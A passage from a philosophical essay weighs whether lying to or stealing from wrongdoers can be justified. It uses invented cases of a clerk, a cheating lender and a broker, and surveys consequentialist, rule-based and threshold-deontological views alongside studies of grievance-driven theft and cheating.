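| Assumption | Benefit | Harm if innocent | Bystanders | Exposure and trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 48 | 2 | 10 | 20 | +16 |
| The chance of exposure is 35% | 39 | 1.6 | 10 | 35 | −7.6 |
| He would dismiss three cleaners | 48 | 2 | 30 | 20 | −4 |
| Exposure would cost 200 | 48 | 2 | 10 | 40 | −4 |
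| The money does the borrowers half as much good | 24 | 2 | 10 | 20 | −8 |

By contrast, if the clerk were certain of the lender's guilt, the total would rise by only 2. Her anger at him is very weak evidence of whether the transfer is a good idea, which depends mostly on whether she gets caught and who else gets hurt.

The formula also favours her by counting the lender's loss only if he is innocent, which assumes that a guilty man's loss doesn't matter. An act consequentialist who ignores desert would subtract the lender's expected loss of 20 whether or not he was guilty, and the original total would fall from 16 to −2.

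Even a positive total doesn't make the transfer right, because she has to compare it with her other options. If she gave the lender's records to a regulator, there might be a one-in-five chance of recovering the whole 600,000. At the same rate, that chance is worth 120 points, and if reporting him made her 30 points worse off, the total would still be 90.

We can judge the case of the murderer at the door without a table. Saving a life matters far more than preventing a false belief about where someone is, so no plausible change in the figures would reverse the verdict. The clerk's case is close, and she would have to invent her figures, much as we invented ours, when she already wants to go ahead.

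### Why many consequentialists want firm rules

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), warned that a lie that is useful at the moment slightly weakens people's trust in what others say, and that society depends on this trust. But he allowed exceptions, mainly for lying to a malefactor when that is the only way to withhold information and withholding it would save someone from a great and undeserved evil. He wanted people to recognise such exceptions openly and define their limits, so that they would not spread. Mill also thought it could be a duty to steal food or medicine to save a life, and he did not require the owner to be a wrongdoer.

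Henry Sidgwick thought we could decide whether a well-meant deception was acceptable only by weighing what it gained against the damage to mutual confidence. That damage is easy to underestimate because it is spread thinly over people the liar will never meet, while the benefit usually goes to someone he can see.

R. M. Hare, a British philosopher, proposed in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that we reason on two levels. In ordinary life we should follow fairly simple principles, such as not lying or stealing, and feel reluctant to break them. When we are calm and have time, we can think critically about which principles to teach and what to do when they conflict. An archangel with perfect information and no bias could calculate the consequences every time, but people can't. The Persians in Xenophon's story had a similar idea when they taught boys simply to tell the truth and left the tricks of war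 for later.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, gives a version of this argument that is more suspicious of people's judgement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, thinks people evolved to believe sincerely that they are acting for the good of the group when they are really serving themselves. If it seems clear to someone that everyone would be better off if he took power, that is only weak evidence that they would be. People therefore need a rule against cheating to gain power for the good of the tribe, even when it would be good for the tribe. Yudkowsky says he doesn't rob banks to fund his altruistic projects. He still regards this as consequentialism, applied to ways of thinking instead of to single acts. He would not recommend the rule to a society of artificial intelligences that judged accurately and were not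 prone to being corrupted by power.

The evolutionary explanation is speculative, but the argument depends only on the fact that people judge in their own favour. The argument applies most strongly when the person breaking the rule stands to gain. A clerk who plans to keep 6,000 for herself should distrust her reasoning much more than a householder who risks his life by lying to a killer.

Hare and Yudkowsky use rules as guides for unreliable people. Brad Hooker goes further in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) and makes rules the test of right and wrong. He thinks an act is wrong when it is forbidden by the code that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone in each new generation accepted it. The time and effort needed to teach the code count too, so it can't contain hundreds of exceptions. But it does include a rule to break other rules when necessary to prevent a disaster.

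Such a code would surely permit lying to the murderer, because nearly everyone already understands the exception and it does little damage to trust. A rule allowing people to steal from anyone they believed had cheated others would do far more harm, because every employer would have to guard against staff who disapproved of him.

The standard objection to rule consequentialism is that it is rule worship. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart asked why someone who cares about good results would keep a rule when he knew that breaking it would do more good. If he adds an exception for each such case, the rules permit exactly what an act consequentialist would do. Hooker answers the point about exceptions by counting the difficulty of teaching complicated rules against them. To the charge of rule worship, he replies that he accepts his theory because it explains what our firm moral beliefs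 have in common and fits them better than its rivals do, not because it follows from a commitment to producing as much good as possible.

That is a reasonable answer, though it gives up much of what attracts people to consequentialism. Hare's version keeps more of that appeal. But if someone really does know that a theft would do more good, Hare's version gives them no reason to think it wrong, except that people who are mistaken feel equally sure.

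### Acts that are right only if nobody knows

If there were no chance of exposure, the clerk's total would rise from 16 to 47.5. Sidgwick thought it could be right to do something secretly that it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend to others. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended this view in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010), arguing that if an act would have the best results provided it stayed secret, a consequentialist should accept that it is right.

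The view is consistent but uncomfortable, because a consequentialist who approved of the clerk's theft might have to condemn it in public to avoid encouraging people with worse judgement. Bernard Williams compared this outlook to that of colonial administrators who govern by principles they don't share with the people they rule. A policy of secret exceptions is also hard to keep secret. If employers learn that many decent people think undetected theft can be right, they will trust even their honest staff less.

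The lie to the murderer needs no such secrecy, since you could announce that you lie to murderers without losing your neighbours' trust. But if the clerk announced that she moves her employers' money whenever she thinks they deserve to lose it, nobody would employ her. This shows that she is relying on trust she would lose if she were honest about her principles, though it doesn't prove that her transfer would have bad results.

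### Does a rule lapse towards people who break it?

Someone might accept the case for firm rules and still say that the rules protect only people who keep them. One reason comes from Kavka, who sees much of morality as a system of mutual restraint, in which each of us gives up lying and stealing but gains far more because others do the same. A free-rider takes the benefit without accepting the restraint. If the people he has exploited break the same rule to recover their losses from him, he has no right to complain of unfairness.

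Kavka's main example is a manufacturer who has an honest contract to sell widgets abroad. Corrupt officials take over there and demand bribes, which his competitors are willing to pay. He has no legal remedy. If he refused, he would lose his life's work and his employees would lose their jobs, and the country would be no less corrupt. Kavka thinks it is permissible for him to pay. Another example is the Italian tax system, as a business executive of the time described it. Companies reported 30 to 70% less than their true profits as an opening bid in negotiations with the tax office. When an American bank's subsidiary reported its profits honestly, it paid more than its fair share.

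The tax case supports lying to wrongdoers less than it seems to. The tax office expected a low figure, so a company that gave one deceived hardly anybody. The rule of honest reporting had already broken down for everyone, which is different from a rule that still works but doesn't protect the few who break it.

Kavka thinks breaking the rule is permissible only if the law gives no effective protection, the cheating really threatens you, and the vital interests of actual people depend on the outcome. These interests must outweigh both the harm to innocent people and the unfairness to those who still keep the rules. The manufacturer who pays a bribe free-rides on any honest competitor who has refused to pay one. More people may then abandon the rule, until it protects nobody. Kavka therefore thinks prominent businesses have a special duty to keep it.

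The blogger Scott Alexander opposes exceptions more strongly in Slate Star Codex's *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization* (2014). He was answering a critic who thought that people fighting sexism should use lies and insults if they work. Jeff Kaufman's *Lying for the Cause* (2014) quotes the critic's complaint that Alexander wasted his effort debating evil views with statistics. The critic compared lies to bullets, arguing that in a real war you use every weapon because the enemy will, whether or not you hold back.

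Alexander replies that restraint between enemies is common and often survives without enforcement. A friend of his in Ireland thought his support for abortion made him responsible for killing millions of babies, while he thought her opposition made her responsible for the suffering of millions of women. She still invited him to dinner and did not harm him. Even politicians who mislead the public usually distort a real statistic instead of inventing one, because they know people punish outright lies. He thinks such norms survive partly because cooperative people seek each other out and exclude those who don't cooperate, and partly because people inherit the norms and avoid destroying them. If one side claims an exception, the other will want one too, and soon neither will have a reason to hold back.

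His best argument is that everyone believes their enemies are evil people doing evil things. A rule that lets you lie to evil people therefore lets nearly everyone lie to nearly anyone they oppose. He adds that restraint limits the damage when you are wrong. He once thought transgender people were making it up, but he defended their rights anyway because he believed in leaving people alone. He later decided he had been badly mistaken about them.

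Alexander is less convincing when he argues that the restrained side usually wins. He cites the early Christians, Gandhi and Martin Luther King, but successful examples are easy to pick, and he concedes that Jews who resisted the Nazis non-violently fared badly. He also accepts that his advice works only where some norms of restraint already exist, so it does not apply to the murderer at the door, who has no truce with the householder to preserve.

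Kavka and Alexander disagree less than they seem to, because the lies they discuss deceive different people. Someone who publishes a false statistic about his opponents deceives his readers, who have broken no rule, so Kavka's conditions would usually condemn him too. Someone who reads a false card number to a telephone fraudster deceives only the fraudster, and this doesn't weaken any useful practice, since nobody benefits when fraudsters can rely on honest answers.

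So a rule can lapse towards someone who breaks it, but only for the people he threatens or exploits, only as far as they need to protect themselves, and only if other people aren't relying on it too. Without these limits, retaliation can go on indefinitely. If two business partners each believe the other lied first, and each lies only in return, neither has a reason to stop.

The lender broke the rules with his borrowers, so on Kavka's view he could hardly complain if they deceived him to get their money back. The clerk is not one of those borrowers, and she also handles the accounts of honest people who trust whoever does her job. In a follow-up, *Be Nice, At Least Until You Can Coordinate Meanness* (2016), Alexander accepts that some people need harsh treatment, such as a man who has driven drunk ten times and begs for his licence back. But an authority refuses him the licence under a rule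 that applies to every driver, and he knows who took it and why. If a stranger stole his car keys every night instead, the roads might be just as safe, but other drivers would wonder whether someone had decided to steal theirs.

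## How much good does it take to override a wrongdoer's rights?

Wrongdoers rarely lose all their rights, and sometimes the only way to stop a harm is to infringe a right that someone still has. Suppose the cheating lender is about to start again in another town, where he would take 100,000 from new borrowers. He relies on a broker to find customers and rent an office. The broker has suspected for months that something is wrong and has been careful not to ask. The regulator can't act in time, and the broker wouldn't believe the truth. You could stop the scheme by telling him, falsely, that the lender has pulled out. He would then cancel the lease and lose a deposit of 16,000.

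The broker isn't innocent, but he is hardly a swindler, and it is doubtful that he is liable to lose the whole 16,000. An act consequentialist would probably tell the lie anyway, because 100,000 is much more than 16,000. An absolutist would refuse to lie whatever the sum. Anyone whose view falls between these two has to say how much good is enough to justify the lie.

### Duties that can be outweighed

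Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, held that we have several basic duties, none of them absolute. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each one settles what we should do unless a weightier one opposes it. They include keeping promises, making up for wrongs we have done, helping people and not injuring them. If you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up, you should break the promise.

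Ross put lying and promise-breaking under the duty of fidelity because he thought that anyone who enters a conversation implicitly promises not to lie. This explains why the murderer at the door is such an easy case. If an armed man forces you to answer him, you have hardly promised him anything. But nobody is forcing you to call the broker, so lying to him would break your implicit promise.

Stealing falls under the duty not to injure others, which Ross thought stricter than the duty to help them. In general, he says, we may not steal from one person to give alms to another. He also recognised a duty to correct distributions of happiness that don't match what people deserve, and the clerk might appeal to this to justify moving the lender's money. But Ross treated that duty as part of a general duty to produce good, so the stricter duty not to injure should normally override it.

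Ross thinks it takes much more good to outweigh one of these duties. If keeping a promise would give one person 1,000 units of good and breaking it would give someone else 1,001, he thinks you should keep it. He offers no formula for how much more is enough. We have to study the situation and form an opinion, much as we judge whether a poem is beautiful, and we take a moral risk whatever we decide. Ross is honest about this uncertainty, but his view gives little help to someone who already wants to tell the lie.

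### Thresholds

Threshold deontologists hold that breaking a moral constraint is wrong even when it would do somewhat more good, but becomes permissible once enough is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates this with the case of torturing an innocent person to save others from a hidden nuclear device. If the threshold lies between two lives and a thousand, the torture is wrong when it would save two people and permissible when it would save a thousand.

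Some threshold deontologists hold that the same level of disaster must be at stake to override any constraint, while others hold that the level rises with the seriousness of the wrong. Only the second view helps much with lies and thefts. If you could break a constraint only to prevent at least a thousand deaths, you couldn't lie to an honest neighbour to save your friend.

The best-known objection is that any threshold is arbitrary, and that nothing justifies setting it at a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand. According to Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, the legal philosopher Larry Alexander goes further. He thinks that deontologists add thresholds only to escape devastating counterexamples, and that the thresholds have nothing to do with the rest of their theory.

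Cook, in a thesis defending thresholds, replies that we can locate them by consulting common-sense moral intuitions. Those intuitions might show roughly where most people draw the line, but Unger's village cases are a reason to doubt that they draw it consistently. It is better to admit that the line is vague. Nobody can name the exact speed at which driving through a village becomes dangerous, but some speeds clearly are. Ross gives a good reason why there should be a threshold at all. If helping people is a real duty, then it can outweigh the duty not to injure someone when enough people need help badly enough.

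Alexander's more ingenious objection is that a threshold can give people a reason to endanger others. Suppose you may kill an innocent person only to save at least a thousand others, and 999 are in danger. You could endanger one more person to reach the threshold, then kill the innocent person and save everyone else. Similarly, if you could lie to the broker only when 160,000 was at stake, you would have a reason to help the lender find more victims first. A threshold deontologist can reply that people may not justify their actions by counting dangers they created. Ferzan says much the same about someone who provokes an attack to get an excuse to hit back.

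A sliding threshold also seems to let people split a large wrong into small ones. Suppose that taking 100 from someone requires a good worth twice his loss, while taking 60,000 requires ten times. If the lender's money would do other people three times as much good as it does him, the clerk may not take 60,000 at once, but apparently she may take 100 on six hundred occasions. The obvious reply is to judge her whole plan. The Holy Office made a similar point in 1679, when it refused to let people keep the proceeds of many small thefts.

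Benefits can add up in the same way. Philosophers disagree about whether curing a million headaches could ever justify killing someone, and a threshold deontologist who just sums benefits may have to say it could. In the broker's case, it matters whether the 100,000 loss would fall on twenty families, at 5,000 each, or on ten thousand people, at 10 each. Twenty families in serious trouble have a much stronger claim than any number of people who would barely notice the loss.

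Critics also object that a sliding threshold is really a form of consequentialism, because a consequentialist who gave extra weight to harms the agent personally causes could reach the same verdicts. That may be true, but the two theories would still explain the verdicts differently. The threshold deontologist thinks that you override one of the broker's rights, and that the broker therefore has a complaint he would not have if his loss were just one harm to be weighed against others.

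### One lie to prevent two

Constraints are puzzling even when only lies are at stake. *Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley 2013) describes a person who could lie to someone, or wrong him in some other way, to stop two other people from doing the same to two more victims. Most people think she still shouldn't do it, but if lies are bad, surely two are worse than one. Scheffler (1985) asks how it can be rational to forbid an objectionable act that would reduce the total number of such acts.

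Robert Nozick raised the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he contrasted constraints with a "utilitarianism of rights", under which we should minimise rights violations, whoever commits them. Shelly Kagan argued in *The Limits of Morality* (1989) that nobody had found a satisfactory justification for constraints.

The puzzle mostly disappears if the person you lie to is the one about to tell the other two lies, because you are stopping him. It remains when the target's wrongdoing is unrelated to what you want to prevent. Suppose a swindler who retired years ago knows where two active swindlers work but has no part in their frauds. By posing as his old partner, you could find them and stop each from deceiving a pensioner.

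Nozick answered that people are separate. The retired swindler has only his own life, and someone else's gain doesn't compensate him. This is true, but the two pensioners are separate people too, and someone is about to use each of them.

Another answer is that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. On this view, you must not lie even to stop the active swindlers from lying, because they are responsible for their own lies. Hogan adds that when you break a rule to stop others from breaking it, you can often only influence them, since they remain free to choose. Hogan's point is less convincing if your lie would get their telephone lines cut off, because they would then have no choice. Critics also find something self-absorbed in a morality that requires people to keep their own conduct blameless while others suffer.

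Some deontologists deny that wrongs add up. On their view, wronging both pensioners is no worse than wronging one, because no one suffers both wrongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, by the same reasoning, deaths wouldn't add up either, and we would have no reason to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one.

The most promising answer appeals to people's moral standing. Bruns (2021) argues that constraints no longer seem paradoxical if morality gives this standing priority over what may happen to people. If it were permissible to lie to anyone whenever that prevented two lies, everybody would have less protection, including the pensioners. They have the same standing as the retired swindler, and they keep it even if someone violates it. This explains why preventing two lies isn't enough to justify lying to him, but it doesn't show that no amount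 of good could be enough. If posing as his old partner would save two thousand pensioners from losing their homes, his standing would be a poor reason not to do it.

### When the target is liable to part of the harm

Unlike the retired swindler, who is not liable to the lie at all, the broker is probably liable to some of his loss. Deceiving the broker therefore needs a combined justification, based partly on his liability and partly on the lie being the lesser evil. *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats* (Bazargan 2014) gives the most detailed account of how such combined justifications work.

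Suppose, purely for illustration, that a full right gives way only when the good is ten times the harm. If a lie would cost an innocent man 10,000, it would have to prevent 100,000 of harm. If he is liable to lose half of that, the ratio protects only the other 5,000, so preventing 50,000 would be enough:

*Good needed = 10 × (total harm to the target − the harm he is liable to)*

Bazargan thinks people are liable in proportion to their responsibility, so we multiply the harm a person threatens by his share of responsibility for it. The lender's scheme would cost borrowers 100,000. If the broker is 8% responsible, he is liable to lose 8,000, which is half his deposit. The table shows how the result changes with his share.

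| Broker's responsibility | Loss he is liable to | Loss his rights still protect | Harm the lie must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16,000 | 160,000 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| 6% | 6,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 8% | 8,000 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| 16% | 16,000 | 0 | No tenfold requirement, but the lie must still be necessary and proportionate |

Since the lie would prevent 100,000 of harm, you may tell it if the broker is at least 6% responsible. But nobody can tell 5% responsibility from 8%, and Bazargan himself says that such figures would be falsely precise. He suggests measuring responsibility in steps of five or ten points, which is too coarse to settle this case.

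Reducing the broker's loss would work better than arguing about his guilt. If you rang him a week earlier, when he could still get half of his deposit back, he would lose only 8,000. Even if he were completely innocent, the lie would then have to prevent only 80,000 of harm, and it would prevent more than that.

Bazargan's example is a careful driver who loses control of her car and endangers a pedestrian. He supposes that she is 5% responsible for the danger, and that on one way of counting this makes her liable to half the harm of death. If the pedestrian would lose sixty years of life, the other half is a harm equal to thirty lost years, and it needs a lesser-evil justification. If the good must be ten times the harm, killing the driver would have to save three hundred years of life, far more than the pedestrian has left.

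Bazargan still thinks a third party may kill her. He says we should discount the harm she isn't liable to, on much the same grounds of fairness McMahan gives for holding her liable. But to get from three hundred years to sixty, the discount would have to make her thirty years count as six. A discount that large does more to justify the killing than her partial liability does, and it leaves little of the protection the ratio was meant to provide. It would be safer to leave the discount out of the broker's case.

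The combined view is more convincing when there are several targets. Most people think it would be wrong to kill many careful drivers to save one pedestrian, even if each driver separately threatens him. That is hard to explain if each driver is fully liable to be killed. On Bazargan's view, each killing also infringes a right, and the infringements add up. Similarly, suppose stopping the lender meant deceiving two brokers, each of whom would lose 16,000 and was liable to lose half of it. The lies would be permissible only if they prevented 160,000 of harm, and they would prevent only 100,000.

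### What the broker is owed

If the broker is liable to lose 8,000 and your lie costs him 16,000, someone owes him the other 8,000. The lender should pay it, since he made the lie necessary. If nobody can make the lender pay, the debt falls on you, which is a risk to consider before lying.

Money may not be enough compensation. Ross says that when we rightly break a promise, we should still feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and make it up to the person somehow. You can apologise to the broker by admitting that he suffered for something that was only partly his fault, without saying that you should have acted differently.

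You would also have to tell him what you did. A man whose car has been taken knows he has lost something and can demand it back, but the broker thinks the lender let him down and won't ask you for the 8,000 unless he learns that you lied. Pushing the cash through his letterbox would restore his money, but he would still believe the lie and couldn't dispute the amount. You may delay telling him until the truth can no longer revive the scheme, but not just because you feel uncomfortable.

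Philosophers disagree about whether people may resist when someone justifiably infringes their rights. Being owed compensation doesn't settle the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, homeowners are entitled to payment when the authorities demolish their houses for a road, but may not stop the demolition by force. Bazargan thinks the careful driver may defend herself, because death is a greater harm than she is liable to suffer. The broker may certainly check your story before he cancels the lease. But if he learns what the lender is planning and keeps the lease anyway, he has done more than fail to ask, and he becomes liable to lose much more.

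### Can a justified act still be wrong?

In *Political Action* (1973), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer imagines a politician who orders the torture of a captured rebel leader because the man probably knows where bombs are hidden in blocks of flats. Walzer thinks the politician may be right to give the order but still does wrong and gets "dirty hands". A good politician would know he was guilty, and Walzer thinks punishment would also be appropriate.

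That sounds like a contradiction. Tanyi and colleagues, adapting work by the philosopher János Kis, describe three ways of making sense of it and test them on police entrapment:

- On the tragic account, neither of two conflicting duties defeats the other, so the person does wrong whatever she does. A mother whom a Nazi doctor forces to choose which of her children will die is in this position.
- On the residue account, one duty wins, but the other leaves behind a duty to make amends.
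- On the account they prefer, the act is right but part of it remains bad. A field surgeon who saves a soldier with a treatment he has refused does the right thing, but he still violates the soldier's autonomy.

They reject the tragic account of entrapment because police officers choose the job and could refuse the operation. Their preferred account fits better. It holds that tempting someone into a crime interferes with his ability to reason morally, which is bad even when the entrapment prevents something terrible.

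They are too quick to dismiss the residue account. They argue that if officers can fully repair the damage, nothing remains afterwards, and that if officers can't repair it, they can't have a duty to. But people who can't repair all the damage can usually repair some of it, or at least explain themselves. The broker's case also shows why badness isn't enough on its own. Anyone might regret that the lie was partly bad, but the 8,000 belongs to one particular man.

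The puzzle is easier if we distinguish doing wrong from wronging someone. Whether you do wrong depends on everything at stake, including the borrowers' losses, but you wrong the broker only if he had a right that you didn't respect. Bazargan uses the terms this way when he says that to infringe a right is to wrong the victim with justification. So lying to the broker can be the right thing to do and still wrong him. Walzer's politician may owe a great deal to the man he tortured, but punishing the politician seems unfair if he had no better option.

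The officer should still have to defend the decision in public. Nathan worries that police officers who think their work involves wrongdoing will become more secretive. Tanyi and colleagues answer that this is why officers must justify themselves openly, since an officer can't be certain that his reasons are good and may get too used to doing wrong. You have no superior who will ask about your call to the broker, so you should send the regulator a full account, including the lie.

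## Who may judge that a target deserves it, and how often are they wrong?

Before you rang the broker, you decided that the lender was about to cheat people, that the broker was partly to blame and that the regulator would come too late. Nobody checked these judgements. If you were wrong about the lender, you cost the broker 16,000 to stop a fraud that was never going to happen. Most of the permissions to lie or steal that philosophers have defended depend on judgements like these, and the people making them are often angry or frightened, or have lost money.

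### Being right about someone doesn't make you his judge

Locke argued that people should not judge their own disputes because self-love makes them favour themselves and their friends, and anger makes them punish others too severely. He thought government could help by providing a settled law that everyone knows, an impartial judge and the power to carry out the sentence. The clerk who secretly moves the cheating lender's money has the power to act, but has no such law or judge to decide whether the lender deserves it.

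Suppose the clerk has seen the lender's accounts and has no doubt that he cheated 2,000 borrowers. Even if she is right, she may lack the standing to punish him. A football spectator may clearly see a foul that the referee missed, but she can't award the penalty. If she could, so could every supporter of the other team who felt equally sure about a different call. Acting in secret also gives the lender no chance to answer. He may have agreed last week to repay everyone, and the clerk might never hear about it.

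Preventing harm requires much less authority. Anyone may pull a footballer off an opponent he is strangling, and anyone may lie to the murderer at the door. The borrowers could also ask the clerk to collect what the lender owes them. But they can't authorise her to punish him, because on Locke's view they gave up their own right to punish when they came under a government.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick argued that if punishing someone would violate his rights unless he was guilty, you must first find out whether he is guilty, from the best position you can feasibly reach. On his view, someone who punishes on a hunch does wrong even if the hunch is correct. Nozick thought this requirement might come from the punisher's situation rather than from any right of the guilty person.

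People who punish suspected wrongdoers without legal authority are vigilantes. A police officer who arrests the wrong man may have to answer to a court, but a vigilante usually answers to nobody. Vigilantes can also start feuds, because the target's friends see only an attack. Secret lies and thefts are less likely to start a feud, but they make mistakes even harder to correct, since the target can't dispute something he doesn't know about.

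Officials may be absent or may be helping the wrongdoer. Locke accepted part of this objection. He reminded defenders of absolute monarchy that monarchs are only men, so a king who judges his own disputes is no better a judge than anyone else. In 1964 black men in Jonesboro, Louisiana, founded the Deacons for Defense and Justice, an armed group that protected civil rights workers from the Ku Klux Klan when the police would not. They seem to have had no better option.

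But lynch mobs in the American South had also claimed that the law was failing, usually saying that the courts were too slow or too lenient. The Deacons were right about the law and were mainly defending people, whereas the mobs killed people for crimes that no court had established, and nobody could undo their mistakes.

If the regulator is taking bribes from the lender, the clerk can better answer the objection that she lacks authority. But her judgement of the lender is no more reliable than before, and she now has to judge the regulator as well. A regulator that closes its file on the lender may be corrupt, or it may have investigated and found nothing illegal, and the clerk would have trouble telling which.

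### Theft after a pay cut

Locke's worry about anger is partly psychological, and researchers have tested how a sense of grievance affects honesty. Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, studied three factories in the American Midwest owned by one company. After losing two large contracts, the company cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of the factories to avoid layoffs. At one, the president spent an hour and a half explaining the cut. He showed charts of the company's cash flow, apologised repeatedly and answered questions for about an hour. At the other, a vice-president announced the cut in fifteen minutes, without apologising, and said he had a plane to catch. Pay at the third factory stayed the same.

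Greenberg measured theft as the company did, by the percentage of stock it couldn't account for. During the pay cut, this was 8.9% at the factory with the curt announcement, 5.7% at the one with the full explanation and 3.7% where pay hadn't changed. The factories did not differ significantly before or after the cut. Among the 143 employees who completed the questionnaires, those who heard the curt announcement reported feeling underpaid during the cut, while those who heard the full explanation reported feeling hardly more underpaid than before.

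Workers at both factories lost the same share of their pay for the same reason. If they had been stealing only to recover what they had lost, we would expect both groups to have stolen about the same amount. The vice-president's manner may have wronged his workers too, but nobody can say how much theft would make up for that. It is also doubtful that the company wronged anyone by cutting pay to save jobs.

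The study has serious limits. The theft figures cover whole factories, so they can't show who stole or why. The explanations were assigned to the two factories at random, but with only one factory for each, some other difference between the factories could be responsible. Few companies would let a researcher repeat the study. Greenberg found a similar pattern in a 1993 laboratory experiment, in which he paid some students less than he had promised, giving them a real grievance, and let them take the money themselves. They took more than he had allowed, but the excess was smaller when he explained the reduction well and showed concern.

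The grievance can be about unfair procedures rather than money. *Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey of staff at 18 fast-food restaurants, found that employees' views about the fairness of procedures helped predict how much theft they saw, while their views about the fairness of pay did not. Some workers think of stealing as part of their wages. Greenberg quotes a study of dock workers who regarded theft as "an entitlement due from exploiting employers."

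### Padding a time sheet and lying about a coin

People also say they would lie more to someone who had treated them unfairly. Schweitzer and Gibson (2008), in *Fairness, Feelings, and Ethical Decision-Making*, asked 116 people at a train station to imagine working hard for a consulting firm and being refused a raise. Half read that the firm had lost money, and the rest read that it had made a profit but could easily replace anyone who left. All then imagined being five hours short of a $500 bonus and being able to slightly overstate their hours on their time sheet.

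On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their likelihood of lying at 2.15 if the firm had lost money and 4.16 if it was exploiting its position. In the second case they also expected to feel much less guilty and much more satisfied afterwards, and they rated the lie's justifiability at 5.13, well above the midpoint. But the firm didn't owe anyone a raise, so the employee had no claim to any of the bonus under the Catholic moralists' standard for secret recovery, which requires that the debt be certain.

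In their other study, which involved a milder grievance, the researchers told 198 people that a shop had raised the price of a snow shovel from 15 dollars to 25 after a storm, either because its supplier charged more or because the shop expected more demand. The shopkeeper then gave them 10 dollars too much in change. People were less inclined to return the money when the shop was profiting from the storm, even though they rated that price rise as neither clearly fair nor clearly unfair. The 10 dollars equaled the price increase, so some of them may have seen it as a refund.

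Both studies measured what people said they would do. Houser, Vetter and Winter (2010), in *Fairness and Cheating*, measured behaviour in an experiment with 502 people in Munich, mostly students. Half of them had 8 euros each to divide with a stranger however they liked, and the strangers had to accept whatever they got. Everyone then tossed a coin in private and reported the result, earning 1 euro for heads and 3 for tails. Nobody could check a single toss, but honest reports should have produced about 50% tails, so the researchers could estimate how many of those who could gain by lying had done so:

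*Cheating rate = 2 × (share reporting tails − 50%)*

Overall, 74.5% reported tails, which implies a cheating rate of 49%. The rate was 64% among people who thought the stranger had treated them unfairly and 46.5% among the rest. It was about 65% among people who had received nothing and about 46% among those who had received something.

To test whether people cheated more simply because they had earned less, the researchers ran the coin toss with another 238 people whose earnings depended on chance. Those who earned least cheated no more than the others, so unfair treatment seems to matter more than low earnings.

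The lie about the coin cost the unfair stranger nothing, because the researchers paid the extra 2 euros. The experiment therefore suggests that people who feel wronged become less honest with others too, but it does not show them retaliating against a wrongdoer. This wider dishonesty would be a bigger problem than retaliation for anyone who hopes that exceptions for wrongdoers will be applied only to wrongdoers.

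People also disagreed about whether anyone had wronged them. Of the 96 who received nothing, 69 called this unfair or rather unfair and 27 called it fair or rather fair. Everyone had decided how to split the money before learning their role, and nearly half of those who became recipients had planned to give nothing. Some of those who called getting nothing unfair had very likely planned to give nothing themselves.

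### Helping the poor and hurting the rich

In the experiments so far, someone had at least arguably behaved badly, but no one had in the experiment reported in *Dishonesty in the Name of Equity* (Gino and Pierce, 2009). A lottery gave some participants 20 dollars and others nothing, and then one person marked another's word puzzles and could misreport the score. According to The Society Pages, a social science website, markers who had lost the lottery understated a winner's score about 30% of the time, which cost the winner money. Markers who had won overstated a loser's score about 70% of the time. If these results are right, envy alone can lead people to cheat someone who was only lucky.

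Gino and Pierce (2010), in *Robin Hood Under the Hood*, looked for the same behaviour among vehicle inspectors. The World Bank's *Robin Hood and bureaucratic malfeasance* reports that 18 of the 249 inspectors passed ordinary cars at a suspiciously high rate, while 9 seemed to favour luxury cars. The inspectors may have sympathised with poorer drivers, though some may have expected repair work in return. Passing a polluting car also does nothing to the rich, and it exposes everyone else to the fumes.

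These papers need more caution than the others. In 2021 Francesca Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School, faced accusations, which she denies, that she fabricated data in at least four studies. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight claims in her lawsuit (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). She has asked the judge to reconsider his ruling on one claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). The researchers at Data Colada, who raised the concerns, believe that many more of her papers contain fake data.

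Pierce (2023) says in *Living #130* that his co-author, Gino, ran both lottery experiments. He and another scholar separately checked the data and found no sign of manipulation, but as of November 2023 he had not posted the data. Pierce (2023) says in *Living #121* that he carried out the inspector study himself. It therefore seems reasonable to give the inspector study some weight, and the lottery experiments very little until someone else repeats them.

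### What onlookers approve of

Onlookers often approve of lies, but mainly of lies that spare the person who hears them. Levine (2022), in *Community standards of deception*, found that people think deception is ethical when it prevents unnecessary harm. Chicago Booth, Levine's business school, describes one of her studies, in which a manager knows that an employee will soon lose his job and the employee asks for news. About 23% of participants thought the manager could lie, but 52% thought so if the employee was getting married the next day.

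In cases like this, people gave similar answers whether they imagined telling the lie or hearing it. Asking whether the hearer would agree to the lie is a useful check, but lies to wrongdoers usually fail it. The fraudster on the telephone would not agree that you should give him a false number. This doesn't make the lie wrong, but the liar can't rely on the hearer's agreement to show that she judged fairly.

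Onlookers also admire some people who break rules to help the victims of injustice. In *Navigating the Paradox of Ethical Transgression*, Westover (2026) asked 423 working adults about managers who secretly compensate mistreated staff, for example by inflating the performance rating of someone who has suffered discrimination. Respondents most often called this good but not required. They were more likely to call it a duty when the injustice was severe or the victim belonged to a marginalised group, and moral outrage explained part of the difference.

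The anger Locke warned about may be part of the explanation, but it is unlikely to be the whole of it, because participants who had to think the case through step by step were also more likely to call the manager's act a duty. The study reveals little about whether real managers judge correctly, because its participants were told what injustice had occurred. A real manager has to work that out for herself, and if the firm ranks its staff, a generous rating for one employee may push an equally deserving colleague down the list.

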